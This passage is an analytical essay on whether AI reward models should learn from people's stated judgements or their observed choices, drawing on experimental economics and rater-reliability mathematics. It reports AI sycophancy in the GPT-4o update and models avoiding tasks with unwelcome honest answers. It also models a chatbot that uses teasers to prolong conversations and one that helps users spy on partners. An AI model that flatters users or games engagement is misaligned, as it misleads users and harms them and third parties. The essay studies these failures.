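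The interviews also support Achen. Six participants said they were unsure about their decisions, and some wanted more information about the patients. Two said that a patient's children should count only if the children or the patient were young, but the descriptions didn't give the ages of either. Someone with this rule might imagine a toddler one week and a teenager the next, and so choose a different patient without changing their values.

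The interviewers' questions may have prompted some of the changes. Each person took part only once, so we don't know whether the new views lasted. The larger kidney study followed people over several sessions, so it is better suited to finding out. Raters who label hundreds of responses rarely have to explain themselves, so they may have fewer chances to change their minds for good reasons.

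## Do people act on the fairness and harm judgements they state?

People often don't act on the fairness and harm judgements they state, especially when doing so requires a sacrifice. They say they would pay more for things than they actually pay, and many who share money fairly in an experiment stop when given an easy way to avoid sharing. In two experiments with electric shocks, people were more willing to cause harm than hypothetical answers suggested. But survey answers can closely match real choices when the decision requires no sacrifice from the person making it. Rating an AI response looks more like that kind of decision.

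### Why economists preferred choices to statements

In 1938 the American economist Paul Samuelson proposed basing the theory of consumer behaviour on what people buy. Economists had explained purchases by utility, the satisfaction a person gets from something, but nobody could observe it. Asking people about it doesn't solve the problem, because they lose nothing by answering wrongly and may even gain. Samuelson pointed out in 1954 that people who will be charged for street lighting according to how much they say they value it have a reason to understate its value to them.

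A preference inferred from choices with consequences is called a revealed preference. The inference works only if the choices are consistent, and the minimum condition is the weak axiom of revealed preference. Someone who picks A when B is available shouldn't pick B on another occasion when A is available. Suppose a shopper buys basket *x* at prices *p*, and a different basket *y* at prices *q*. The axiom then requires:

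if p·x ≥ p·y, then q·x > q·y

Here p·x is the cost of basket *x* at prices *p*. In words, if the shopper could have afforded *y* when they bought *x*, then *x* must cost more than *y* whenever they buy *y*. For example, when bread costs $2 and cheese costs $4, a shopper buys three loaves and one cheese for $10, though one loaf and two cheeses would have cost the same. Bread then falls to $1, and the shopper buys the second basket for $9, although the first would now cost only $7. No fixed preference between the baskets can explain both purchases, unless the shopper is indifferent.

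In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker extended the condition to chains of choices, so someone who picks A over B and B over C must not then pick C over A.

People who waver break these rules. Participants in the two-week kidney study broke them on hard pairs of patients, unless they thought the two patients had equal claims. Economists can loosen the rules by working with probabilities, as the Bradley-Terry model does, and require only that someone who usually picks A over B and B over C usually picks A over C. Observing choices instead of collecting statements gives people a reason to take the answer seriously, but it doesn't remove the wavering.

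The economist Amartya Sen raised a different objection. A polite guest may leave the last apple in a bowl, yet take that same apple if the bowl holds another one. This breaks the weak axiom, even though the guest's tastes and manners haven't changed. The observer has overlooked that the guest cares whether taking the apple leaves none for anyone else. This problem is common in judgements of fairness, because what counts as decent often depends on what else a person could have done.

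### How much do people overstate what they would pay?

Economists still have to rely on what people say when no market exists. To value a wetland, for instance, they ask people what they would pay to protect it. Hypothetical bias is the amount by which what people say they would pay exceeds what they actually pay. Researchers usually report it as a ratio, where 2 means that people said they would pay twice what they did.

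In 2001 the economists John List and Craig Gallet pooled 29 experimental studies and found that the average ratio of what people said they would pay to what they actually paid was about 3. In *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (2005), Murphy, Allen and colleagues found an average ratio of 2.60 across 83 comparisons from 28 studies, but a median of 1.35. The ratios ran from 0.76, where people paid more than they had said, to 25.08. A few very high ratios can pull the average this far above the median.

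*Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, a larger analysis of 462 observations from 87 studies, estimates the overstatement at a factor of two. It also criticises earlier researchers for removing outliers arbitrarily, which matters a great deal with data this skewed.

The estimates also differ because researchers include different studies. In List and Gallet's data, two figures from a single study were at least 17 times the average of the other figures of the same kind. Both came from asking people how much they would accept to give something up, and the researchers had collected the hypothetical and real answers by different methods. Murphy and colleagues therefore included only studies that used the same method for both kinds of answer, and only questions about what people would pay.

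Larger sums seem to bring more exaggeration. In Murphy and colleagues' simplest model, a stated value of $7.18 corresponded to a ratio of 1.84, and a stated value of $26.55 to a ratio of 2.59. The bias was smaller when people chose between options than when they could name any amount. It was larger among students, but nearly all the students had answered in classrooms or laboratories, so the setting may explain the difference. Murphy and colleagues warn that results like these depend on the model used, since no theory explains the bias. *Task familiarity and contextual cues predict hypothetical bias in a meta-analysis* (2012) reports that models fit the data substantially better when they include how familiar the task is and what cues the situation provides.

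Exaggeration matters less for comparisons than for amounts. Someone who doubles every figure still ranks everything in the same order, and a reward model trained on comparisons learns only from that order. Murphy and colleagues cite a review by Carson and others that found a correlation of 0.89 between values from surveys and values inferred from market behaviour, so survey answers can reflect the relative value of things even when the amounts are wrong.

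The order can change, though, if people exaggerate more about some things than others. Suppose someone would really pay $20 for a concert ticket and $15 to protect a wetland. If they say they would pay $20 for the ticket and $30 for the wetland, the ranking reverses. There is weak evidence that people exaggerate more about public goods, such as a wetland, than about private ones. Raters could similarly overstate their concern about whatever a decent person is supposed to care about.

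### Giving when taking is allowed

Economists often use the dictator game to study fairness with real money. The experimenter gives one person, the dictator, some money and lets them pass any part of it to an anonymous stranger, who has no say. A purely selfish dictator would keep everything. In most experiments, more than 60% of dictators give something, and the average gift is about 20% of the money.

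Many economists took this giving as a revealed preference for fairness. In 2002 James Andreoni and John Miller varied how much each dollar given away was worth to the recipient, and nearly all their participants chose consistently, as if following a stable preference.

*On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games* (List, 2007) changed the options instead. Both players received $5, and the dictator received another $5. In the standard version, the dictator could give away any of the extra $5. In other versions, the dictator could also take money from the recipient. In the last version, both players first earned their money by sorting mail for a charity.

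| Version | Dictators | Gave something | Average transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give up to $5 | 24 | 71% | $1.33 |
| Give up to $5 or take $1 | 46 | 35% | $0.33 |
| Give or take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | −$2.48 |
| Give or take up to $5, earned money | 47 | 6% | −$1.00 |

In dictator games, letting dictators also take one dollar from the other player halved the share who gave anything. When they could take as much as they could give, giving nearly disappeared. Yet most people were not simply selfish, since with earned money, 66% neither gave nor took, and only 13 of the 47 took anything.

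Some of these dictators may break the weak axiom. The averages imply that about 10 of the 46 people who could take a dollar did so, and about 20 neither gave nor took. Anyone in the second group who would have given in the standard version breaks the axiom, because they could have kept everything there too. But 43% neither gave nor took, compared with 29% who gave nothing in the standard version, and that difference could be chance in samples this small.

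The people who took the dollar don't break the axiom, since the option was new, but they are still a problem for the usual theories of fairness. Someone who dislikes being better off than the recipient enough to give money away shouldn't want to get further ahead by taking money. Each person played only one version, so we can't tell who would have switched.

List suggests that people infer what is expected of them from the options they are given. An experimenter who hands over $5 and asks how much to pass on seems to expect a gift, so keeping it all looks mean. Once taking is possible, giving nothing looks less mean, because the dictator could have taken money instead. The economist Nicholas Bardsley goes further in *Dictator game giving*. He also found that adding an option to take could reverse generosity, and concluded that giving may be an artefact of the experiment, with people doing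 what they think the researcher wants.

A more charitable reading, based on Sen's apple example, is that people do care about decency, but what decency requires depends on the options they have. On either reading, giving in the standard game is poor evidence that the same person will be generous elsewhere.

### Not looking, and leaving

People can also behave unfairly by making sure they don't know what their choice does to someone else. Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang tested this in 2007 with a dictator game that had only two options:

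| Dictator's choice | Dictator gets | Recipient gets, conflicting version | Recipient gets, aligned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $6 | $1 | $5 |
| B | $5 | $5 | $1 |

When dictators knew they were in the conflicting version, 74% chose B, the fair option, which gave them $1 less than A and the recipient $4 more. Other dictators saw only their own payments. They knew that a coin toss had decided which version they were in, and they could find out which with a free click. Among those in the conflicting version, only 37% chose B. About half of the dictators in this group didn't click, and all of those chose A.

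A dictator who doesn't look can feel fairly innocent, because either choice then gives the recipient $3 on average. But looking first and then picking the option that gives the recipient $5 would raise that average to $5 and cost the dictator only 50 cents on average. The recipient would gain $4 for each dollar the dictator gave up, the same rate that 74% accepted when they could see both people's payoffs from the start. If dictators had cared only about who got what, most of those who had to click to see the recipient's payoffs should have done so.

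Perhaps some dictators were too lazy or impatient to click, or felt that doing nothing was less blameworthy. Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, removed these explanations by having dictators open one of two folders, one labelled as revealing the recipient's payment and the other as not revealing it. Opening either folder took the same effort, and the experimenters couldn't tell who had chosen what. The share choosing the fair option fell from 78% to 22%. However, the percentages and the reported test imply that each of the groups compared had only nine dictators, and the p-value of 0.028 is one-sided. A two-sided test would give about 0.057.

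Later experiments with thousands of participants found a smaller but clear effect. About 40% of people avoided the information, and generous choices fell by about 16 percentage points.

Some people will even pay to avoid being asked to share. In 2006 Dana, Daylian Cain and Robyn Dawes let dictators leave a $10 game with $9, in which case the recipient would get nothing and never learn about the game. About a third left, though they could have stayed and kept all $10, or kept $9 and given the recipient $1. Almost nobody paid to leave when the recipient wouldn't find out about the game anyway, so those who left in the first case seem to have cared what the recipient would think of them.

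Edward Lazear, Ulrike Malmendier and Weber reported in 2012 that letting people skip the game for free also reduced the number who shared. Paying people to enter attracted mainly the least generous sharers. An experimenter who makes everyone play therefore counts as fair many people who would have avoided the game if given the choice.

Some people also avoid charity collectors who come to their homes. DellaVigna, List and Malmendier left flyers at some American homes announcing when a collector would visit, and these households were 9% to 25% less likely to open the door than households without a flyer. When the flyer included a "do not disturb" box to tick, donations fell by 28% to 42%.

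Raters can't avoid the issue in this way, so their judgements show what people think when they are made to consider it. Those judgements may be a good standard for a chatbot, but they don't predict what the same people would do if they could avoid the issue.

### Fair answers with nothing at stake

The dictator game can also be played with imaginary money, so researchers can compare how fairly people say they would divide money with how fairly they actually divide it. In *Paying £1(£5) or Nothing in Dictator Games*, Brañas-Garza, Espín and Jorrat (2025) had 1,195 people in the UK divide £1 with a stranger. Some were certain to be paid, some had a one-in-ten chance, and some were told the payments were hypothetical.

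The three groups gave almost identical amounts on average, around 42%. Answers about imaginary money were closer together than the paid ones and clustered around an equal split, although the researchers had expected them to be careless and scattered.

A gap appeared when the stake was raised to £5 with 308 new participants. People playing for real money gave £1.57 on average, compared with £2.05 for those playing with imaginary money and £2.12 for those with a one-in-ten chance of being paid. The £1 stake may have been too small to tempt anyone to keep more for themselves.

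A follow-up with 299 people makes this gap harder to interpret. Among those who read that the payments were hypothetical, fewer than 30% were sure that no real money was involved. When the instructions only asked people to imagine the situation, about 10% were sure. When the instructions said outright that the money they earned was not real, which worked best, about 70% believed it.

In that follow-up, people who saw the "hypothetical" wording gave £1.64 on average, compared with £2.05 under a similar instruction two weeks earlier. This 41p difference between two unpaid groups is nearly as large as the 48p difference between paid and unpaid groups. The later group had first answered a question about how likely real payment was, which may have changed how they approached the task. Brañas-Garza and colleagues have some evidence that real money makes people less fair, but an effect of this size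 is easy to confuse with the effect of a change in the instructions.

The clustering may matter more for AI training. If people with nothing at stake converge on the respectable answer, raters will agree more with each other, and perhaps with their own earlier answers, but their answers won't be any closer to how they behave. High agreement is therefore not evidence that people act on their judgements.

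### Saying and doing harm

Few experimenters can test real harm, but Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) came closer than most in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*. Their 208 participants first answered hypothetical trolley dilemmas. Later, some had to choose between letting five mice receive an electric shock and redirecting it to a single mouse. The shock was fake, but participants weren't told so. Others only read about this choice and said what they would do.

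People who only imagined the mice were twice as likely as people facing real mice to refrain from shocking the single mouse. People's answers to the trolley dilemmas did not predict what they did with real mice, but did predict some of what they thought and felt while deciding.

Many participants who pressed the button seemed apologetic afterwards. In Medical Xpress' *People make different moral choices in imagined versus real-life situations* (2018), Bostyn suggested that people can give the most socially acceptable answer to an imaginary dilemma because "we do not have to live with the consequences", and that the pressure to do the right thing is greater when the mice are real. On this view, the behaviour was the more moral response and concern for appearances distorted the stated answer, which is the opposite of what the dictator games suggest.

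The trolley dilemmas were about people dying and the real decision was about mice getting a shock, so someone could sensibly answer them differently. This makes the failure to predict less striking. Colman, Gold and Pulford emphasise this difference in victim and harm in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, and note that they had published comparisons of real and hypothetical trolley problems several years earlier.

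Unstable answers would also weaken the link. If both the judgement and the choice vary from day to day, the correlation a researcher observes is lower than the true one:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(r₁ × r₂)

Part of any mismatch between what people say and what they do is the inconsistency they would show if asked the same question twice. In Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's retest of dilemmas, repeated judgements had a correlation of 0.66. If real choices were equally unstable, a true correlation of 0.5 between judgement and choice would appear as 0.33. Averaging several dilemmas would make the judgement steadier, so inconsistency could hide a modest link from a study of this size but probably not a strong one.

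The comparison between real and imagined mice doesn't have this problem, because the dilemma was the same in both and random wavering wouldn't obviously favour one side.

In 2012, Oriel FeldmanHall and colleagues studied whether people would keep up to £20 or give up some of it to spare another person painful electric shocks. People who considered a bare hypothetical version of the choice were much more protective of the other person than people who made it with real money. As the researchers added detail to the hypothetical version in a second study, the answers moved closer to what people did with real money.

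In FeldmanHall's experiment the harm served a selfish end, while in Bostyn's it meant that four fewer mice would be shocked. In both, people were more willing to allow a real shock than hypothetical answers suggested. If raters share this tendency, they may mark a response as unacceptable when they would tolerate or even want it under the pressures of a real situation. This is a guess from two experiments about shocks, neither of which involved judging a text.

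### When survey answers matched real votes

Until 2003, some Swiss towns voted by secret ballot on whether individual immigrants could become citizens. Voters received a leaflet describing each applicant, including their country of origin, age and education. These votes allowed an unusually good test of survey answers. For a paper published in 2015, Jens Hainmueller, Dominik Hangartner and Teppei Yamamoto showed Swiss citizens invented applicants described in the same terms, asked whom they would accept, and compared their answers with the real votes.

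The survey matched the votes closely. In the version that matched best, people saw two applicants side by side, and the estimated effect of each characteristic was, on average, within about two percentage points of its effect in the real votes. For example, if coming from a particular country had raised an applicant's rejection rate by 20 points in the ballots, a typical survey estimate would have been 18 or 22. Voting on an applicant is a judgement about fairness to a real person, and people might well have hidden their prejudices from a researcher.

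Because the ballots were secret, the researchers couldn't check whether each person voted as they answered. They could only compare the effects of the characteristics across the whole group, where individual inconsistencies in opposite directions would mostly cancel out. The researchers also surveyed the right population with the right information, and a sample of students matched the votes considerably less well. Companies that hire whoever is available online can't assume that the answers they collect will match behaviour as closely.

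Survey questions can also predict how individuals behave in paid games. Armin Falk and colleagues had several hundred students in Bonn answer many questions and make choices with real money, then kept the questions that best predicted the choices. For generosity, they kept one about how willing people are to give to good causes and one about how much of an unexpected €1,000 they would donate. Falk's team later asked about 80,000 people in 76 countries these questions. Because the team selected them for their predictive power, an arbitrary question about fairness would probably predict behaviour less well.

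### Insincere answers, or answers to a different question?

One explanation for the gap between what people say and what they do is that they say what makes them look good. This would explain why people choose roughly equal splits when the money is imaginary, and why some dictators paid a dollar so that the recipient would never hear of the game. If this is the main cause, people's answers should match their behaviour more closely when the answers are anonymous or honesty is rewarded.

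But people may also honestly state a moral judgement that they don't act on. Someone can believe that they should share money equally, keep it anyway and feel bad about it. Their behaviour doesn't show that the judgement was false or insincere. In contrast, "I would pay $30 to protect the wetland" is a prediction about the speaker, so the speaker's behaviour can prove it wrong. Most research on hypothetical bias concerns predictions of this kind.

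If the tasks measure different things, the gap should shrink when researchers make the tasks more alike, as it did when FeldmanHall's team added detail. Judgements of what is proper should also change when the game changes. Erin Krupka and Weber tested this in 2013 by asking people to rate how socially appropriate each action was in several versions of the dictator game, including one that allowed taking. They paid people whose ratings matched the most common one, which gave participants a reason to report the shared view accurately. These ratings, together with a concern for money, predicted how behaviour changed between versions. People's sense of what is acceptable seems to influence what they do, but it competes with self-interest and depends on the options available.

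Both explanations are probably partly right, and they apply to raters to different degrees. Raters earn the same whichever response they call more harmful, so they don't face the dictator's temptation to keep the money. They also judge someone else's words and don't have to predict their own conduct. In these respects they are closest to the Swiss voters, who also compared cases on paper and had little to gain or lose from the result.

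Wanting to look good could still distort a rater's answers. The voter had a secret ballot, but the rater's employer can see every label, so the rater has more reason to give the answer the employer seems to want. The rater also has less reason to think hard about a difficult case, because one label among thousands changes almost nothing, whereas the voter was deciding what happened to a real applicant.

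A more direct test would compare raters' harm labels with what the same people ask chatbots for in private. Someone who marks instructions for picking a lock as harmful may well look them up when locked out of their own house. The label could still be sincere, because people can want an answer for themselves that they don't want a chatbot to give to everyone.

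## Should a model learn from what people choose instead of what they say?

Choices can correct some of the faults in what people say, but they are a poor training target for fairness and harm. People often choose things they later regret, and the person harmed by a response may not be the one who chose it. Choices are more useful for learning whether an answer helped the user who asked for it.

### The case for behaviour

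A hired rater loses nothing by preferring the worse of two answers, but a user with a real question bears the consequences. For this reason, economists traditionally trusted people's choices and dismissed their statements. This view has some support, since people overstate what they would pay for things.

Choices are also plentiful. Chatbot users constantly rephrase questions, copy answers, keep talking or leave, and a developer can record all of this without hiring anyone. Because users aren't asked to rate anything, the wording of a rating question can't distort the data.

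Social media companies already learn from what people choose. In April 2023 Twitter's ranking algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement with each tweet, such as replying to it or lingering on it for at least two minutes. Such a system relies on revealed preferences, because it treats engagement as a sign that the user wants to see the tweet (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*).

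### Why economists stopped trusting every choice

Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How Are Preferences Revealed?*, distinguish the preferences that would explain a person's choices from those that represent the person's real interests, which they call normative preferences. They expect the two to differ most when people choose passively, face a complex decision, have little experience of it, are the target of marketing, or have to weigh the present against the future.

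Some evidence on passive choice comes from retirement savings. When new employees at four American companies had to sign up for the savings plan, 25% to 43% had joined after six months. When the companies enrolled everyone who didn't object, 86% to 96% were in the plan. The employees' views about retirement can't have differed that much between the two systems, so many of them were accepting the default. A user who never changes a chatbot's default tone may not have really chosen it either.

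Choices over time cause a deeper problem, because a person can sincerely make opposite choices at different times. Suppose a task costs 4 units of effort and brings a benefit of 6 in the next period, and someone gives half weight to anything that isn't immediate. In advance, the task is worth −2 + 3 = 1 to them, so they plan to do it. When the time comes, the effort counts in full and the task is worth −4 + 3 = −1, so they put it off. A student might likewise set up a chatbot in the morning to make them work through their homework, then at midnight pick the response that just gives the solution.

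What people say can expose such conflicts. At one company, two-thirds of employees surveyed said they were saving too little. A third of those planned to save more within two months, but almost none did. Someone who looked only at behaviour would conclude that the employees were saving the right amount. Beshears and colleagues think it would be strange to work out a person's interests without considering the person's own opinion, though they don't take such statements at face value.

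They also suggest giving some choices more weight than others. New credit card holders pay about five times as much in fees as experienced ones, presumably not because they prefer to pay late, so experienced holders' behaviour is a better guide to what people want. Choices that people make without a default, after training, or with confidence also deserve more weight. Averaging people's choices won't correct a shared mistake, such as many workers' belief that their employer's shares are safer than a diversified fund.

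### What to do when choices conflict

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, accept that choices conflict but still want to judge people's welfare by what they choose. Their solution is to use only the choices that are unambiguous. Roughly, they count option x as better than option y for a person if:

the person never chooses y when x is available

If a person sometimes chooses x and sometimes y, the rule leaves the two unranked. It never produces a cycle in which x beats y, y beats z and z beats x.

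To apply it, somebody has to decide which features belong to the options and which belong only to the occasion of choosing. Bernheim and Rangel suggest imagining that someone else makes the decision on the person's behalf. A red car is still red when somebody else picks it, so colour belongs to the option. When the person chose and the order in which they saw the cars belong to the occasion. This seems a natural test for AI training, because a developer who trains a model on people's choices is letting the model make later choices for them.

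The rule gives no answer for the student, who chose one kind of tutor in the morning and the other at midnight. Some people would trust the morning choice because it was free of temptation, and others the midnight one because the student felt how hard the work was only then. Bernheim and Rangel argue that choices alone can't settle which choice to trust. Asking the student which one should count doesn't help, because the student must answer that in advance too, away from the temptation and the work, as with the morning choice.

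This caution makes the rule less useful when people waver a lot. In the two-week kidney study, participants made their usual choice on the hard pairs about 86% of the time. At that rate, someone has only about a 5% chance of choosing the same patient 20 times in a row, so the rule would usually leave the pair unranked. The Bradley-Terry model would turn the same choices into a clear difference in score. Bernheim and Rangel prove that their approach gives nearly the same results as ordinary welfare economics when inconsistencies are small, but the inconsistencies on those pairs were large.

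The rule becomes more useful if we can discard some choices. Bernheim and Rangel would ignore a choice when there is evidence that the person misunderstood the options. Their example is an American in Britain who looks left and steps into traffic coming from the right. The pedestrian knew that the British drive on the left and didn't want to be hit. By the same reasoning, a developer should ignore a user's approval of a false medical answer if the user believed it was true.

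### Chips, salad and two chatbot answers

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, use a bowl of potato chips at a party to explain the problem. A guest eats nearly all of them, and the host kindly refills the bowl. But the guest may have hoped the host would take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

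In their model, a user goes through a series of items, such as posts or videos. Part of the user is thoughtful and wants to stop at some point, while another part is impulsive and sometimes moves on to the next item regardless. The average session then has these properties:

length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

*v* is the value of an item while the user still wants more, and *W* is what the user could have gained by spending the time elsewhere. After each item, *q* is the probability that the thoughtful part still wants to continue, and *p* is the probability that the impulsive part carries on anyway. The first term in each formula covers the part of the session the user wanted. The second covers the extra items, and for each of these the user gains nothing and loses *W*.

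We can apply this to a chatbot by treating each message as an item. Someone asks about a sore knee. Answer A gives sound advice and stops. Answer B gives the same advice, then offers to reveal the one exercise that most people get wrong. Answer C is more thorough and raises further questions that the user is glad to explore. I've set *v* at 3 and *W* at 1 for all of them and invented the other numbers:

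| | q | p | Messages read | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: advice only | 0.50 | 0.20 | 2.25 | 3.75 |
| B: advice with a teaser | 0.50 | 0.75 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| C: more thorough advice | 0.79 | 0.20 | 5.0 | 9.3 |

If the developer treats the answer that leads to the longer conversation as better, B beats A, even though a user who thought about it afterwards would prefer A. Conversation length also can't distinguish B from C, although C is far better for the user. The developer would have to ask people what they valued or find other evidence of it.

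If the developer keeps making B's teasers more tempting, the user's net benefit falls. At *p* = 0.8 the average conversation reaches six messages and the net benefit is zero. Beyond that the user is better off not opening the app and quits. The developer would see engagement rise steadily until then. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only the strength of the temptation changes, the setting that produces the longest sessions always leaves the user with no net benefit.

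The model assumes that the platform wants only to make its users happy, so all of this can happen without a greedy company. It also assumes that only the preferences of the user's thoughtful part count. Most people would probably agree in the case of chips, but Bernheim and Rangel would call this a further judgement that the choices alone can't justify.

### What Twitter users said about their feeds

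Milli and colleagues tested whether Twitter's ranking algorithm gave people what they said they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users and collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person, along with the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants saw both sets mixed together in random order and said how each tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

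The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger than the recent ones (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (0.24). They also left readers feeling worse about those opponents (0.17). The comparison tweets came from accounts the readers had chosen to follow, so following angry people can't explain the difference.

When asked what they wanted to see, users did not prefer the political tweets that the algorithm had picked, which suggests that they don't simply enjoy the angrier tweets from those accounts. Yet earlier experiments at Twitter had found that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithm than with a chronological feed, so the algorithm was an improvement if judged by behaviour alone.

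The result is weaker evidence against the algorithm than it may seem. The finding about preferences applies only to political tweets. Although the algorithm's selection unexpectedly made readers angrier, sadder and more anxious, it also made them happier, as the researchers had expected. Some participants may also have said they didn't want hostile tweets because that is the respectable answer.

Milli and colleagues also built a feed from the tweets each person said they valued most. It contained less anger and hostility, but it may have shown people more of what they already agreed with.

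### The flattering GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company began to withdraw the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed the update's changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. It also acknowledged that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers.

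Before the release, some expert testers told OpenAI that the new version's behaviour felt slightly off. But a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and the results of the company's standard tests looked good. OpenAI released it and later called that the wrong decision. In this case, the testers' considered judgement was a better guide than the users' reactions.

OpenAI changed several things at once, and its account doesn't include an experiment that isolates the thumbs ratings, so the episode doesn't prove that they caused the flattery. A thumbs-up is also closer to a quick opinion from someone with a real question than to a revealed preference, because the user already has the answer and gives up nothing by rating it. The episode is therefore better evidence against relying on people's immediate reactions than against learning from choices in general.

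### When someone else bears the harm

In both cases, the main complaint was that users got something that wasn't good for *them*, but fairness and harm often involve another person. For example, the first section described a user who asks how to read a partner's private messages. Nearly everyone who asks this will prefer a list of spying apps to the suggestion that they talk to their partner. They may understand both answers, choose the same one every time and never regret it. Their choices would pass every test that Beshears and colleagues or Bernheim and Rangel propose, and a model that learned from these choices would help people spy on their partners.

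Economists call this kind of effect on an outsider an externality. They deal with it by counting the preferences of everyone affected, but the partner isn't in the conversation, so there is no data on what the partner prefers. A hired rater has nothing to gain from reading the messages and can consider both people.

The same problem arises with fairness. Many people in the dictator games kept more money when they could avoid learning what their choice cost the other player. A model trained on those choices would learn to do the same.

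The Twitter study gives only indirect evidence of harm to others. Readers felt worse about their political opponents, who had no say in what the readers saw, but nobody measured whether this led to any harm. OpenAI reported that the flattering model sometimes fuelled users' anger or encouraged impulsive actions. That could clearly hurt other people, but OpenAI didn't report an estimate of how often it did.

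A developer could still use people's behaviour to learn which answers are useful and their stated judgements to learn which are harmful. The two would sometimes conflict, as they do over the spying apps, and the developer would have to decide how much weight to give each. A system that learns from behaviour can also change what its users want, which makes their later choices harder to interpret.

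### Language models' own principles and choices

Researchers have begun to look for a similar gap in language models. A model's "preference" here means only a tendency to pick one option over another. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) asked models about general principles, then gave them specific cases. For example, they asked whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes about jobs, then had the models choose "she" or "he" for a nurse and for an engineer.

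On average, the probability that GPT-4.1 followed a given principle differed by 37 percentage points between the general question and the specific cases. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the average difference was 36 points. On questions about equality and fairness, the differences were 20 points for GPT-4.1 and 25 for Gemini. Some of these differences aren't contradictions. A model can accept sacrificing one life to save five and still refuse, in a specific case, to sacrifice two. In the nurse example, the model had no neutral option.

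How closely a model's stated values match its choices can depend heavily on whether it is allowed a neutral answer. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) had 24 models rank 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, by choosing between pairs of them in the abstract. They compared this ranking with the one implied by the models' choices in 3,000 dilemmas. When Llama 3.1 405B had to choose one value every time, the two rankings had a correlation of about 0.2. When it could also answer "depends" or "equal preference" in the abstract comparisons, the correlation rose to about 0.7, because only its clearer preferences counted.

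When neutral answers were allowed in the dilemmas too, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models. So many answers were neutral that the few remaining choices gave a poor ranking. The reported gap for the same model could therefore be large or small, depending on which answers it was allowed to give.

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) object that Gu and colleagues' specific cases were still hypothetical. They had 20 models choose between two tasks and then start on the one they picked. The models strongly avoided questions whose honest answer the user wouldn't want to hear. The average effect implies that a model would pick such a question over an otherwise similar one with a welcome answer only about 14% of the time. The researchers see this avoidance as a hidden form of flattery, but they didn't compare these choices with what the models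 said they preferred when no task followed.

None of these studies shows that models inherited the gap from human raters. Gu and colleagues expected a gap because models learn from human text, which is full of inconsistency, but they didn't test this explanation. Wang and colleagues couldn't examine the models as they were before the later stages of training, so they don't know which tendencies those stages added. To find out whether raters are responsible, researchers would need to measure the gap before and after preference-based training, and also compare models trained by raters who act on their stated judgements with models trained by raters who don't.

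## What do unstable judgements do to a reward model?

When raters flip their judgements at random, the gaps between a reward model's scores mostly shrink without changing which responses score higher. Flips do more damage when they are more common on some kinds of response than on others, because the model can then rank responses in the wrong order. The usual accuracy figures barely reflect this damage. Researchers have studied these effects by deliberately swapping labels, but nobody seems to have trained a language model's reward model on comparisons that the same raters judged twice.

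### From repeated labels to a flip rate

To predict what instability does to a model, we first need to turn repeat agreement into a flip rate. Suppose a rater departs from their usual label with probability *e*, independently each time. They give the same label twice if they flip neither time or both times, so the share of repeated labels, A, is:

A = (1 − e)² + e²

Solving for *e* gives:

e = (1 − √(2A − 1)) / 2

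The hate-speech raters repeated 74.5% of their labels, so 2A − 1 is 0.49, its square root is 0.7, and the flip rate *e* is 0.15. The people who chose between AI responses repeated 68.0% of their choices, which gives a flip rate of 0.20.

These figures are minimums, because the formula assumes that every item is equally hard. Suppose instead that the hate-speech raters always gave the same label to 49% of the texts and labelled the other 51% by coin toss. They would still repeat about 74.5% of their labels, but their average flip rate would be about 25%. Any other mixture of easy and hard texts with the same repeat rate gives a flip rate between 15% and 25%.

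How the flips are spread also determines how much extra raters help. If three raters share the same usual label and each flips 15% of the time, their majority is wrong only when at least two of them flip:

3 × 0.15² × 0.85 + 0.15³ ≈ 0.06

If raters are equally likely to make an error on every text, taking the majority of three independent ratings lowers the error rate from 15% to 6%. But if raters change their judgements only on texts where they choose at random, the majority is no more accurate than a single rating, and the error rate is about 25% either way.

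### Smaller gaps between scores

Now suppose that a share *p* of raters usually prefer response A to response B, and that every rater flips with probability *e*. A wins when someone who prefers A doesn't flip, or when someone who prefers B does:

recorded share for A = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + (1 − 2e)p

If 90% of raters usually prefer A and *e* is 0.15, A wins only 78% of the recorded comparisons. The Bradley-Terry model converts a share into a gap between two scores by taking ln(share / (1 − share)), so the reward model learns a gap of 1.27 instead of 2.20. The same calculation for other levels of agreement gives:

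| Raters who usually prefer A | Recorded share for A | Gap without flips | Gap with flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 57% | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| 75% | 67.5% | 1.10 | 0.73 |
| 90% | 78% | 2.20 | 1.27 |
| 99% | 84.3% | 4.60 | 1.68 |

The gaps stay in the same order, because a larger *p* gives a larger recorded share when *e* is below 0.5. A developer who uses the scores only to pick the best of several responses therefore loses little.

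However, the largest gaps shrink the most. Without flips, the gap at 99% agreement is about twice the gap at 90%, but with flips it is only about a third larger. Even if every rater usually preferred A, the gap could not exceed 1.73. As a result, when a developer adds a harm score to a helpfulness score, a gravely harmful response is penalized only slightly more than a moderately harmful one, and a little extra helpfulness can make up the difference.

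When raters waver because their preference is mild, the reward model should learn a smaller gap between the two responses' scores. But flips caused by misreading the screen contain no information about the responses, so the gap shouldn't shrink because of them.

### When some comparisons flip more than others

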